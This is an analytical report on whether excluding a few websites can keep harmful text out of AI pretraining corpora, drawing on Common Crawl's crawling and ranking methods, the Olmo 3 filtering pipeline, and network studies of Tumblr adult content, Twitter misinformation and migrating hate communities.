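# Do a few sources put harmful material into AI pretraining data, and is filtering them enough?

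## How a web page becomes training text, and what the question asks

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Developers later tune the model to follow instructions. Most of a typical corpus comes from the public web, which contains pornography, hate speech, extremist tracts, state propaganda and instructions for dangerous technical work. Developers would like to keep at least some of this out. One way that takes little computation is to exclude whole websites by name, without reading their pages.

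How well blocking sources works depends on where the harmful text comes from. Researchers who map social networks have found cases where a small, densely connected set of accounts produces most of some kind of harmful content and other accounts reshare it to a far larger audience. In those cases, removing the small set sharply cuts the audience. If web text followed the same pattern, a developer could remove most of the harmful text by blocking a few sources. But it may not, because a crawler misses most of the web, filters discard most of what it collects, and a further step deletes copies. Together, these steps could change how concentrated the sources of harmful text are by the time a model trains on it.

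### What the crawl holds

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a nonprofit has collected since 2008. It holds more than 10 petabytes, according to Common Crawl's *About* page. In a study for Mozilla, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) checked 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3.

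Common Crawl publishes a new release, or snapshot, about once a month. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. The June 2026 snapshot holds 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains (names such as example.org), according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Of those pages, 479 million were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The rest, roughly three quarters, were return visits, so a corpus that pools many snapshots starts out with many captures of the same page.

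Common Crawl's archive covers a small fraction of the web. Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the open web the archive captures. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because servers now generate most pages on request and the total has no limit. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, described the monthly sample as "by no means comprehensive". The crawler discovers pages through links and through sitemaps, the lists of pages that some sites publish. It favours sites that the rest of the web links to closely, but takes only some of the pages even from those (Common Crawl, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

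Baack found that Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive. Its director argued that researchers need this material to measure how common hate speech is in a given country, so whoever uses the data should sort the content. Staff intervene by hand only against spam, because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler.

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners list what crawlers may visit, so an owner can block its crawler with two lines. Facebook and the New York Times block most or all of their pages this way. The crawl engineer told Baack that the crawler also never finds pages linked only from Facebook posts. A platform that lets the crawler in may still contribute very little. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Behrendt (2022) raised the coverage question on the same mailing list. In reply, Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel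 recalled debating whether it made sense to crawl a few hundred thousand YouTube pages at all, "a ridiculously small fraction of the site's content", when the archive keeps the page around a video but not the video.

This complicates the network account, because much of what a network study observes is resharing inside one platform. A bridge community often does this resharing. It is a group that writes little of the harmful material itself but passes it from its producers to everyone else. If that group works inside Facebook, most of its reshares never reach the crawl. The crawler can collect only material that is copied onto the open web, for example when somebody pastes a text into a blog or a news site republishes it.

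### One page through the pipeline

Suppose someone publishes a hateful essay on a small personal website. Another page links to it, and the address enters Common Crawl's database, which held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. If the site ranks high enough, a monthly crawl fetches the page and stores its HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Whoever builds a training corpus from the crawl then decides whether to keep the essay. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a recent pipeline step by step.

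The Olmo team first extracted the readable text from the HTML in 104 snapshots, which run to the end of 2024. They then applied a blocklist, a list of websites whose pages the builder drops regardless of content. Their blocklist covers spam and adult content. The blocklist for *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, covers the same categories and removed about 2.3 billion of 41.4 billion documents. The essay gets through unless its website is on the list, and people compiling a list of spam and pornography sites have no particular reason to include it.

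The next filters apply rules of thumb about form. They drop texts that are too short or too long, consist largely of symbols, or contain heavy repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier also drops everything not in English. A fluent hateful essay in English passes all of these filters because none of them checks what a text argues.

Deduplication then removes copies. If fifty other sites have reposted the essay word for word, one copy remains. Software that compares overlapping runs of words also catches copies that differ only in a header or footer. Builders use different rules to choose which copy to keep. Olmo's team kept the most recently crawled one from each cluster of near-copies. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, kept the one that ranked higher for source and quality, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Under either rule, the remaining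 copy may not come from the site that first published the essay.

Olmo's team sorted the surviving documents into 24 topics (one is "Adult Content") and 20 tiers of quality within each topic. They decided how much of each topic to use partly by training many tiny models on different mixtures and comparing the results, and they drew more heavily on the higher-quality tiers. They then added text from other sources. In the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code. The rest come from mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedias.

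The losses along the way are enormous. These are the web documents left at each stage of *Olmo 3*:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Captures in 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After the blocklist and the filters on form and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
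| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one capture in eighty reached the mix, though a good part of the loss consists of repeat captures of pages that did survive.

Other builders order the steps differently. CuraWeb's builders first removed exact copies, which cut the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applied the blocklist. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a paper on a compact model for Hindi, describes a process that starts with the blocklist and ends with a language model that rates each remaining text for educational value and toxicity. That language model is a document classifier, meaning a model that scores a page by its content. The blocklist checks only the page's address, so the classifier is the first step that checks what the essay says. Reflection also filtered harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data.

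### People reached and documents kept

A network study measures how many people some content reached, so a post with a million views matters far more than a post with none. A corpus audit counts documents, so a page that a million people read and a page that nobody opened count equally once a crawler has collected them. Popularity matters only indirectly, through the links that lead the crawler to a page.

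In training, a document's weight matters instead of its audience. A document of *n* tokens that the developer includes *r* times makes up *rn/T* of a training run of *T* tokens. Beam's developers discarded the lowest eleven of twenty quality tiers of English web text and included the best of the rest up to about twice, for an average of about 1.5 passes. So depending on its quality score, a harmful page can be counted twice or left out, however many people read it.

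Resharing also has a different effect: on a social network, each reshare can add viewers, while in a corpus it adds a duplicate document that deduplication usually removes. But if fifty websites carry copies, the crawler is more likely to find at least one, and a blocklist has to name all fifty sites to exclude the material.

Removing a source also works less well than the network comparison suggests. Suspending an account early enough prevents later reshares, but blocking a website while building a corpus removes only the pages crawled from that site. Copies already posted on other sites stay in the corpus.

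### Counting by producer and counting by host

The "source" of a text can mean its producer or its host domain. The producer is the account or organisation that first publishes the text. The host domain is the website where a crawler finds a copy. A blocklist can filter only by host domain, because that is what a page's address shows.

To measure what a blocklist could achieve, take all the harmful documents of one kind in a corpus and count them by host domain. Order the domains from the largest count to the smallest, so that *h*₁ is the number of harmful documents on the first, *h*₂ on the second, and so on down to *h*ₙ on the last. The removal share is

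R(k) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

or, in words, the harmful documents on the *k* largest harmful host domains divided by all harmful documents. If R(10) is 0.9, a developer who blocks the right ten websites gets rid of nine tenths of the harmful documents. The curve climbs steeply at first if a few sites dominate, and in a straight line if every site holds the same number. As for what counts as a small *k*, a thousand domains would be about 3 in every 100,000 of those in the June 2026 crawl.

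Counting by producer and counting by host domain can give very different results. Suppose one propaganda office writes 100 articles, 1,000 websites each repost all of them, and the corpus contains no other harmful documents. Concentration by producer is total, because one office wrote all 100,000 harmful documents, but concentration by host domain is as low as it can be with 1,000 sites. Each site holds 100 documents, so R(k) is k/1,000. Blocking ten sites removes 1% of the harmful documents, and removing 90% requires blocking 900 sites.

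Deduplication makes the problem worse. If the developer blocks 900 sites and then removes duplicates, the remaining 100 sites still carry all 100 articles between them, so the finished corpus contains the same 100 texts as it would with no blocklist. If the developer deduplicates first, as in *CuraWeb*, only one copy of each article remains. If those copies fall at random among the 1,000 sites, blocking 900 sites then removes about 90 of the articles. A figure for R(k) therefore means little unless we know the pipeline stage at which it was measured.

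The opposite is just as possible, because a blogging service can host thousands of unconnected writers under one domain. If all the harmful posts in a corpus were on that service, R(1) would be 100% even if no producer had written more than a handful. Blocking the domain would remove all of those posts, but it would also remove every harmless post on the service, such as recipes and travel diaries.

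### "Explains" and "suffices"

Two claims need separate tests, because either can be true without the other. The first is that the network account explains how harmful text gets into a corpus. The second is that blocking or down-weighting a few sources is enough to keep it out.

The few-sources explanation holds for the harmful documents in a corpus if they trace back to a few producers and the accounts or sites that reshared their work. The propaganda office meets this condition, but the blogging service does not. R(k) doesn't measure authorship, so checking the condition requires evidence of who first published a text and how it spread.

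Filtering a few sources is enough only if several conditions hold at once. R(k) must be high for a *k* small enough that people could plausibly assemble and check the list, which means hundreds or a few thousand domains, not millions. The filter must also remove few harmless pages along with the harmful ones, a condition that filtering out the blogging service fails. Down-weighting, where the developer keeps a site's pages but trains on them less, loses less of the harmless text but leaves in more of the harmful text.

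The harmful documents that remain must also have too little effect on the trained model to matter, and removing a high percentage doesn't guarantee that. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix were harmful, there would be 3.15 million harmful documents, and a blocklist with R(k) at 95% would leave more than 150,000 of them. Finding out whether a model picks up anything harmful from 150,000 documents among three billion requires training models with and without them and comparing how they behave, because counting documents can't show this.

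## Tumblr: a small core of producers and the blogs that reshared them

Adult content on Tumblr is one of the clearest examples of material that comes mostly from a small core of producers. Tumblr is a blogging platform where users post entries, usually with images or video, follow other blogs, and repost ("reblog") other people's entries on their own blogs. In *On the Behaviour of Deviant Communities in Online Social Networks*, Coletto, Aiello and colleagues (2016) concluded that a few small, densely connected communities produced most of Tumblr's adult content, and that it reached at least 450 times as many users as produced it. They also concluded that removing a modest number of blogs would stop most of the spread.

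Both results concern the audience. What they mean for a corpus depends on how the researchers found the blogs and what they counted.

### Finding the blogs through search logs

Coletto and colleagues identified adult blogs on Tumblr from the search queries that led people to them, since a blog that many people reach by searching for pornography probably contains some. They sampled 146 million clicks on tumblr.com addresses from a major search engine's US records for January to July 2015. The clicks came from about 26 million distinct queries and led to 2.7 million blogs.

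The researchers started with 5,503 adult search terms, drawn mostly from adult websites and lists of performers, with Spanish translations. They collected the blogs that these searches led to, leaving out any with fewer than two different matching queries or fewer than three clicks. They then took the tenth of the remaining blogs with the highest proportion of adult queries, added every query that had led to those blogs to the list of terms, and used the longer list to find more blogs. After six rounds, both lists had almost stopped growing, and the list of blogs had reached 198,000.

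Only about 30% of the 198,000 blogs on this list drew mostly adult queries, so many of the rest were probably about something else and had some adult content. The list also misses any adult blog that nobody reached through the search engine, which biases it towards popular blogs, as the researchers acknowledged. When they later measured how the content spread, they treated two communities from the list as the only producers of original explicit material, and they didn't measure how much adult content was on blogs outside the list. So the claim that a small core produces most of the content is partly an assumption.

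### Producers, bridges and their audiences

The researchers then built two graphs by following links up to three steps outward from the 198,000 blogs. The follow graph, a snapshot from December 2015, has 130 million blogs and 6.9 billion links from followers to the blogs they follow. The reblog graph covers reblogs made during that month and has 14 million blogs and 472 million links. About 105,000 of the 198,000 blogs appear in the connected part of the reblog graph, where they make up less than 1% of the blogs.

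An algorithm split the listed blogs into four communities based on how heavily they linked to one another. Coletto and colleagues looked through 250 blogs in each. In the two largest, more than 90% of the blogs posted only explicit content. Blogs in the two smaller communities, which the researchers called bridge communities, occasionally posted adult content, often by reblogging it. The table gives the size of every group, including the audiences outside the four communities.

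| Group | Size | What its members did |
|---|---|---|
| Larger producer community | 48,000 | Posted explicit content for heterosexual users |
| Smaller producer community | 16,000 | Posted explicit content for gay men |
| Larger bridge community | 9,000 | Posted mainly about celebrities |
| Smaller bridge community | 3,000 | Collected varied content, including nudity |
| Direct rebloggers | About 2 million | Reblogged producers' posts |
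| Indirect rebloggers | 2.4 million | Reblogged those posts from someone else |
| Followers | Almost 24 million | Followed a producer but reblogged nothing |
| Unintentionally exposed | Up to 40 million | Followed someone who reblogged the posts |

The figure of 40 million is an upper limit, because some of those people were inactive or never scrolled as far as the post. The rebloggers and followers alone number about 28 million, compared with 64,000 producers.

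The producers were tightly linked to each other but not isolated from other users. Links between the listed blogs were about 50 times as dense as links in the whole reblog graph. Small groups tend to be denser anyway, so Coletto and colleagues also compared the real network with one whose links they had rewired at random, keeping each blog's number of links the same. Ordinary users reblogged the producers almost 7 times as often as in the random version, and the bridge communities between 16 and 53 times as often.

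### How much the bridges carried

The 16-to-53 figure counts every reblog of a bridge blog, whatever the post contained, and the larger bridge community posted mainly about celebrities. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that bridge communities carry adult content to everyone else. Counting reblogs of the producers' own posts is a better test.

On that count, the bridge communities did little to spread the material. Ordinary users reblogged producers directly about 28 million times in the month, while about 3,000 members of the bridge communities did so 56,000 times, or 0.2% as often. Among users who got the content second-hand, fewer than 7% of reblogs came through a bridge community. Most of the material went straight from the producers to ordinary users, who also passed on most of what spread further.

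Coletto and colleagues nevertheless described the bridges as several orders of magnitude more effective than other rebloggers. They based this on an efficiency measure for a group of users *U*:

η = r_r / (r_d × |U|)

Here r_d is the number of reblogs the group made, r_r is the number of times other users reblogged the content from the group, and |U| is the number of people in the group. The bridges scored 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 22,000 times the other direct rebloggers' score of 6.7 × 10⁻⁸.

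Most of that gap comes from dividing by |U|. The ratio r_r / r_d already gives the average number of onward reblogs for each reblog a group makes, so it doesn't grow just because a group is larger. Dividing it by group size lowers the scores of large groups just because they are large. If the 2 million ordinary rebloggers were split into 667 groups of 3,000, each group would score about 667 times higher, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

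Multiplying the scores by group size undoes this. With 3,000 bridge members and 2 million others, each bridge reblog led to about 4.5 further reblogs and each ordinary one to about 0.13, so the gap shrinks to a factor of about 34. These group sizes also fit the paper's other figures. At those rates, 56,000 bridge reblogs would lead to about 250,000 further reblogs, and 28 million ordinary ones would lead to about 3.8 million. Bridges would then account for about 6% of further reblogs, in line with the reported "less than 7%".

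A factor of 34 is still large, and being reblogged by a bridge blog helped a post spread. But there were very few bridge blogs, and they reblogged little of the producers' material, so removing all of them would have barely changed the audience. In this case, the three-part account (producers, bridges, wider network) reduces to producers and the wider network.

### Erasing the largest blogs

Coletto and colleagues also simulated erasing every post from a chosen set of Tumblr blogs and measured how many of the users who reblogged adult content would still receive any. Finding the best set to erase is hard because audiences overlap. A user who reblogs from two producers still gets the content when one of them disappears. No known fast method always finds the best set, so the researchers tried two shortcuts. One ranked blogs by how many other blogs their content reached, and the other by in-degree,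 the number of blogs that reblogged them directly.

Erasing the top 5,000 blogs by reach cut the number of rebloggers who received the content by nearly 80%, compared with just over 50% for the top 5,000 by in-degree. Erasing the top 25,000 by reach cut the number by almost 100%.

The simulation takes one month of reblogs and deletes some of them. It doesn't account for producers opening new blogs, users replacing the sources they lost, or anyone moving to a different site, so the 80% is only the immediate loss of audience. That figure also covers only people who reblogged, who are far fewer than the 24 million who just followed.

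The number of producer blogs left online matters more to a corpus builder than the size of their audience. Deleting 5,000 blogs removes most of the audience but leaves at least 59,000 of the 64,000 blogs in the two producer communities. If all the blogs had posted the same amount, about 92% of the producers' posts would remain. The true figure could be lower, since the most popular blogs may also post the most, but Coletto and colleagues didn't report how many posts each blog held. Even deleting 25,000 blogs would leave at least 39,000 producer blogs online, with almost nobody reblogging them.

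A crawler could still collect those pages, because it doesn't need anyone on Tumblr to reblog the posts. Outsiders could find these blogs too, since every blog on the list had at least three clicks from a search engine in the search logs. The simulation erased the top blogs along with every reblog of their posts, but a blocklist naming the same blogs would leave the reblogged copies in place, and deduplication would have to reduce their number.

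Tumblr is also a real example of the blogging service imagined earlier, since all the blogs in the study had tumblr.com addresses. Blocking that domain would exclude all 64,000 producers, but also the other blogs in a follow graph of 130 million, most of which had nothing to do with pornography. A filter that listed individual blogs would leave the others in but would need tens of thousands of entries. Either filter may remove little text, because Tumblr posts are usually images or video and a text corpus keeps only the words around them.

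### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Coletto and colleagues doubted that their results would carry over to other kinds of content, noting that adult content is far more widespread than, for example, material promoting anorexia, and probably behaves differently. *Pornography consumption in Social Media* (2016), by Coletto, Aiello and colleagues, added data from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with 39 million users and 600 million links. Producers of adult content there were again a small group in dense clusters, about 1% of the users in the network of "favourites". But consumers made up only 5% of the Flickr sample, compared with 22% on Tumblr.

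The researchers attribute this partly to Flickr having no reblog button. That can't directly explain all of it, because most of Tumblr's consumers were followers who reblogged nothing, and they alone made up about 18% of the sample. Reblogs may have led many of them to the producers, but Tumblr's users may also have been more interested in the material.

False news on Twitter is also concentrated, but among the people who share it rather than those who produce it. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) matched Twitter accounts to US voter records by name and location and followed 664,391 registered voters from August to November 2020. It counted a tweet as fake news if it was about politics and linked to a website on a list of outlets with poor editorial standards. Only 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of these tweets. Fake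 news was more concentrated than 99% of the other Twitter topics measured.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one of these "supersharers". For the average follower, supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available from the accounts that person followed.

Supersharers mostly passed on other people's material, unlike the producers on Tumblr. Retweets made up 74.7% of the average supersharer's tweets and original tweets only about 6%, and the fake news they posted consisted of links to articles on other websites. The researchers traced the Tumblr content to 64,000 blogs, from which some 2 million people reblogged it directly, while the 2,107 supersharers did most of the sharing on Twitter, regardless of who had written the articles. Suspending them all would have reduced the audience for those articles, but crawlers could still have found every article on its original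 website.

Other studies of Twitter found similar concentration. According to *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, ten accounts originated over 34% of the low-credibility content in the eight months after researchers identified them, and 1,000 accounts (0.25% of the total) originated over 70%. An account "originated" content if it introduced it on Twitter, even if someone else wrote the article. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) covered almost 300 million tweets. On an average day, about 800 verified accounts drew roughly 35% of all reshares of vaccine misinformation, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s account drew over 13% of retweets.

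The evidence on hate speech is weaker. In *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion*, Goel, Sahnan and colleagues (2023) used automatic classifiers to label posts on Reddit, Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated network similar to Twitter. They classed users with five or more hateful posts as highly hateful. These users started 70% of the chains of more than 50 replies or reshares on Reddit, 88% on Gab and 56% on Twitter.

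But these cascades include harmless posts, and on Twitter and Gab, hateful users' harmless posts tended to set off larger cascades than their hateful ones. On Twitter, the poster's hatefulness made little difference to the overall distribution of cascade sizes. The figures show that some hateful people are well connected, but not how few people write most of the hate speech.

### What happened when platforms removed accounts

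The static Tumblr simulation did not show how well removal works when people can react. In the *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), Baribi-Bartov and colleagues partly addressed this by testing whether a platform could pick the right accounts in advance. They identified 1,639 top sharers using only August data, and calculated that suspending them would have removed 66.8% of the panel's fake-news tweets from September to November.

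That is less than the 80% they could attribute to supersharers in hindsight, because some of the heaviest sharers in the autumn hadn't yet stood out in August. A website blocklist can have the same problem, since people compile it from past crawls and apply it to later ones. The calculation also assumes that no suspended user returns under a new name, which the researchers said a suspension can't guarantee.

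They also tested a gentler measure, a cap of 50 retweets a day. It would have removed 42.4% of the supersharers' fake news, but also 45.6% of their other posts, so it would have reduced their sharing overall without singling out false material.

Twitter banned more than 70,000 accounts between 6 and 12 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* by Stefan McCabe and colleagues of how the bans affected a panel of about 550,000 US users matched to voter records. Users who followed at least one of the banned accounts had shared more links to misinformation than the average panel member before the bans, but shared fewer than average afterwards. The number of users in the panel's group of roughly 600 heaviest misinformation sharers fell by more than half, and the number of accounts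 sharing the QAnon conspiracy theory fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Many of these users had left voluntarily.

The effect on followers suggests that the bans also reduced sharing by people who kept their accounts. But the attack on the Capitol and the end of the election season happened around the same time as the bans, and either could have changed what people shared or led some to leave.

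Twitter also seems to have targeted misinformation poorly when it chose which accounts to remove. Research Career's *De-platform effect checked* reports that Twitter removed 1,361 panel members, or 0.25% of the panel, who had shared nearly a quarter of the panel's misinformation. The supersharers in the other study made up about the same share of their panel but accounted for 80% of its misinformation. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and panels. But the supplement to the supersharer study also supports this reading, reporting that 62.6% of the supersharers were still active on Twitter in December 2021.

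The results are worse over a longer period. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets about COVID vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022. They grouped the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. For each community, they used the earlier data to forecast what would have happened without Twitter's interventions, then compared the forecast with what happened.

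The January bans worked in the community that included Donald Trump's account. The odds that a tweet in the data came from that community fell to 0.14 times the forecast. But in the period from March 2021, the odds were 3.6 times the forecast for a neighbouring community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times the forecast for right-wing commentators. Vaccine-sceptical communities' share of the tweets rose from about 25% before Twitter's policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. Broniatowski and colleagues criticised the *Nature* study for not examining separate communities or long-term effects.

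Their figures measure shares of a conversation, so if health agencies and ordinary users stopped tweeting about vaccines as the pandemic faded, the sceptics' share would grow even if they posted no more than before. The researchers describe their results as associations for this sort of reason. Still, the audience and activity around a removed core didn't simply disappear, whereas in the Tumblr simulation they do. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers have reached no consensus on whether such removals work.

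### Hate groups that move and return

Neil Johnson's group at George Washington University has studied what happens when banned groups can move to other platforms. *Social media cluster dynamics create resilient global hate highways* (Johnson, Leahy and colleagues, 2018) traced links between hate groups on Facebook and VKontakte, a Russian social network. After Facebook banned Ku Klux Klan material, supporters built nearly 60 groups on VKontakte, some with Ukrainian members. When Ukraine banned VKontakte because of its conflict with Russia, the supporters returned to Facebook and gave their groups Cyrillic titles, which the researchers thought probably made them harder for Facebook's software to detect.

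Velásquez, Leahy and colleagues (2020), in *Hate multiverse spreads malicious COVID-19 content online beyond individual platform control*, extended the map to about 6,000 linked communities with about 10 million users. They warned that a platform's moderators could think they had broken up a hate network whose members were still connected through other platforms.

In *Adaptive link dynamics drive online hate networks and their mainstream influence*, Zheng, Sear and colleagues (2023) mapped a larger network, covering 13 platforms over two and a half years. They found 1,848 hate communities, defined as those where at least two of the 20 latest posts contained hate speech. These communities had created 340,246 links to one another and 2.9 million links to 404,416 mainstream communities.

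The links here run from hate communities to mainstream ones, though the overall pattern looks like Tumblr's small core with a huge surrounding network. Members of a hate community can use the links to visit a mainstream community and post there, and a crawler that followed them would go in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues left out links from mainstream communities to hate communities, which a crawler would need to go the other way.

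They also simulated removing communities. Removing hate communities shrank the largest connected cluster faster than removing mainstream ones did. But it left the other clusters larger on average, and the researchers think new activity can start in such clusters.

The group's latest model goes further and predicts that removal can backfire. In *How hate spreads online and why it returns* (2026), Xu, Hui and colleagues simulate a fixed number of communities, some hateful and some not. Links join communities into clusters, moderators occasionally break a cluster up, and a new piece of hate content passes between members of the same cluster. When the number of communities is large, their simplest formula for whether the content spreads across the whole system comes down to

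κ ≈ (v_c × β) / (v_f × γ)

where v_c is the average chance that two clusters merge when the model picks them, v_f is the chance that a cluster breaks up, β is the chance that a community passes the content to another in its cluster, and γ is the chance that it stops passing the content on. The content spreads widely if κ is above 1.

Removing hateful communities can backfire because v_c depends on the mix of communities. As a made-up example, suppose clusters merge with probability 0.9 when a link joins two communities of the same type and 0.1 when it joins two of different types. If 90% of communities are hateful, the average merge probability is 0.756. If half are, it falls to 0.5 because more of the possible links cross between types. At 10%, it returns to 0.756 because most communities are then non-hateful and link readily to one another. If spreading requires an average above 0.6, cutting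 the hateful share from 90% to 50% stops the spread, but cutting it further to 10% restarts it.

This result depends on a doubtful assumption. In the basic model, non-hateful communities pass on hate content as readily as hateful ones, and the total number of communities never changes. Removing a hateful community therefore amounts to replacing it with a non-hateful one that is equally likely to spread hate. Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which non-hateful communities resist the content, but they don't test the model in detail against data. The model gives a reason why removals might backfire in some networks, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that they have.

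Some bans reduce activity. According to *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018), after Reddit banned one hate community, its users commented less, and more of them stopped commenting altogether. In other cases, the community survived elsewhere. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that when Reddit banned r/incels in November 2017, two standalone forums, incels.is and incels.net, appeared and grew rapidly. Users of r/The_Donald also moved to their own website.

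Such a move may count as a success for a platform, because a standalone forum usually has a smaller audience. It also changes which websites hold the material, which matters to anyone building a corpus. Reddit, like Tumblr, is too broad a domain to block for the sake of one community. Once the community has its own website, corpus builders can exclude its new posts by blocking one domain, and they lose little harmless text. But a blocklist drawn up before the move won't include the new site until somebody notices it and adds it.

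## Links as the route into a corpus: Common Crawl's ranking and Reddit's votes

The Tumblr bridge communities passed on little of the adult content, and their reblogs stayed inside one platform. On the open web, the nearest equivalent to a bridge is someone who links to harmful material without writing any of it. Such links can determine whether a crawler visits a site and how many of its pages it takes. Common Crawl ranks websites by the links between them. OpenAI relied on links even more when it built the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for.

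### How Common Crawl ranks websites

Common Crawl learns of far more pages than it can fetch. An average monthly crawl contained 3 billion pages, with links to more than 25 billion different addresses, according to slides by the organisation's crawl engineer (Nagel, 2023, *Data Collection and Use Cases for NLP*). The crawler has to choose among those addresses, and Common Crawl has changed its method twice. Until 2012 it used PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search engine, which gives a site a high score if other high-scoring sites link to it. From 2013 it relied mainly on lists from the search engine blekko, which donated its rankings of 140 million websites. Since 2017 it has used a measure called harmonic centrality.

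Harmonic centrality measures how few links separate a website from all the others. For a website *v*, the score is

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), summed over every other website *u*

where d(u, v) is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from *u* to *v*. A site that links directly to *v* adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site three links away adds 1/3. A site from which no path leads to *v* adds nothing.

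Common Crawl's staff have given different accounts of which links raise a site's score. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, wrote that a site with a high score can reach many others in a few steps, which would reward outgoing links. Baack, who interviewed the crawl engineer, reported that the score depends on incoming links. Baack's version makes more sense, because otherwise any site could raise its score by linking to many others. It also fits Burns's advice to site owners to seek a link from a site "deeply embedded in the web's core", because such a link could be worth more than dozens from isolated sites.

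For example, suppose a new website that nobody links to gets one link from a hub that 10,000 other sites link to. The hub is one step away and adds 1 to the website's score. The 10,000 sites are two steps away and add 1/2 each, or 5,000 in total. Sites further out add a little more. Suppose the owner instead sets up a link farm, a group of websites that exist only to link to a target. If the farm has 500 sites and nobody else links to them, they add 1 each, or 500 in total, about a tenth of what the hub's link added.

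Linking the 500 farm sites to one another doesn't raise the target's ranking, because each site is already one step from the target. PageRank is easier to inflate with interlinked spam pages, according to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*.

How much a link adds also depends on the paths that already exist. If the 10,000 sites could already reach the website in three steps, the hub's link shortens each path to two, and each site's contribution rises by only 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2. The gain is then about 1,700 instead of 5,000. A second hub linked from the same 10,000 sites would add at most 1. So after a site's first link from the well-connected part of the web, similar links add little.

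The effect is much larger on the real web, where each monthly release of the link graph covers between 94 and 163 million domains, according to Burns. If 30 million of them can reach a site in exactly four steps, its score is 7.5 million. One link that shortens all those paths to three steps would raise the score to 10 million, while the 500 farm sites would still add only 500.

The formula doesn't account for why one site links to another. A newspaper article that links to an extremist forum shortens the paths to that forum by the same amount whether it criticises the forum or praises it. The links that do most to raise a harmful site's ranking may therefore come from ordinary, popular websites whose owners have no sympathy for the material.

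### From rank to page budget

A domain's rank determines how many of its pages Common Crawl samples. In *URL seeds*, Allison (2024) asked Common Crawl's mailing list how the crawler now chooses pages, and Nagel replied that the approach had not changed apart from minor adjustments. Nagel's slides give the limits for 2022. A host here is one server name, such as a single blog's subdomain on a blogging platform.

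| Limit | Top-ranked domains | Domains ranked below 64 million, or new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between these extremes, the limits fall on a logarithmic scale. They are maximums, and a page must still be selected for a particular crawl. Nagel described that selection in reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Each address starts with a score based on links. The software raises the score for every day since the last visit, and by more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It lowers the score for every day since it last saw the address, and again if the page returned an error. It then discards addresses below a threshold and takes the highest-scoring ones from each domain until it reaches the limit. An address that the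 crawler hasn't come across for 13 months is dropped from the database.

These rules constrain large harmful sites more than small ones. Fifty hateful essays on a personal website fit within a limit of 1,000 addresses, so they only have to score above the threshold. A forum with a million threads needs a high rank before the crawler will take many of them. Each domain has its own limit, so an owner can also raise the total by spreading pages over more domains. A thousand low-ranked domains have a combined limit of a million addresses, though their pages might still score too low for the crawler to fetch them.

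Spammers have got in this way. In October 2017 the crawler found a cluster of linked spam sites and collected 56 million of their pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl. The pages came from 70,000 domains, an average of 800 each. Common Crawl responded by capping the number of subdomains it visits per domain and by looking for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. The case shows that a large enough group of websites can enter the crawl without help from hubs. This matters for propaganda operations that run many sites, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, and for the sites that link to them.

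Harmful material can also get in through blogging platforms. In a 2021 version of the link graph, wordpress.com ranked 18th and blogspot.com 24th among all domains, and each had more than 5 million known subdomains. A hateful blog on one of these platforms shares the platform's high rank and large budget, which it wouldn't have on its own domain. But each domain is allowed at most 500,000 subdomains, so the blog has to compete with millions of others for a place.

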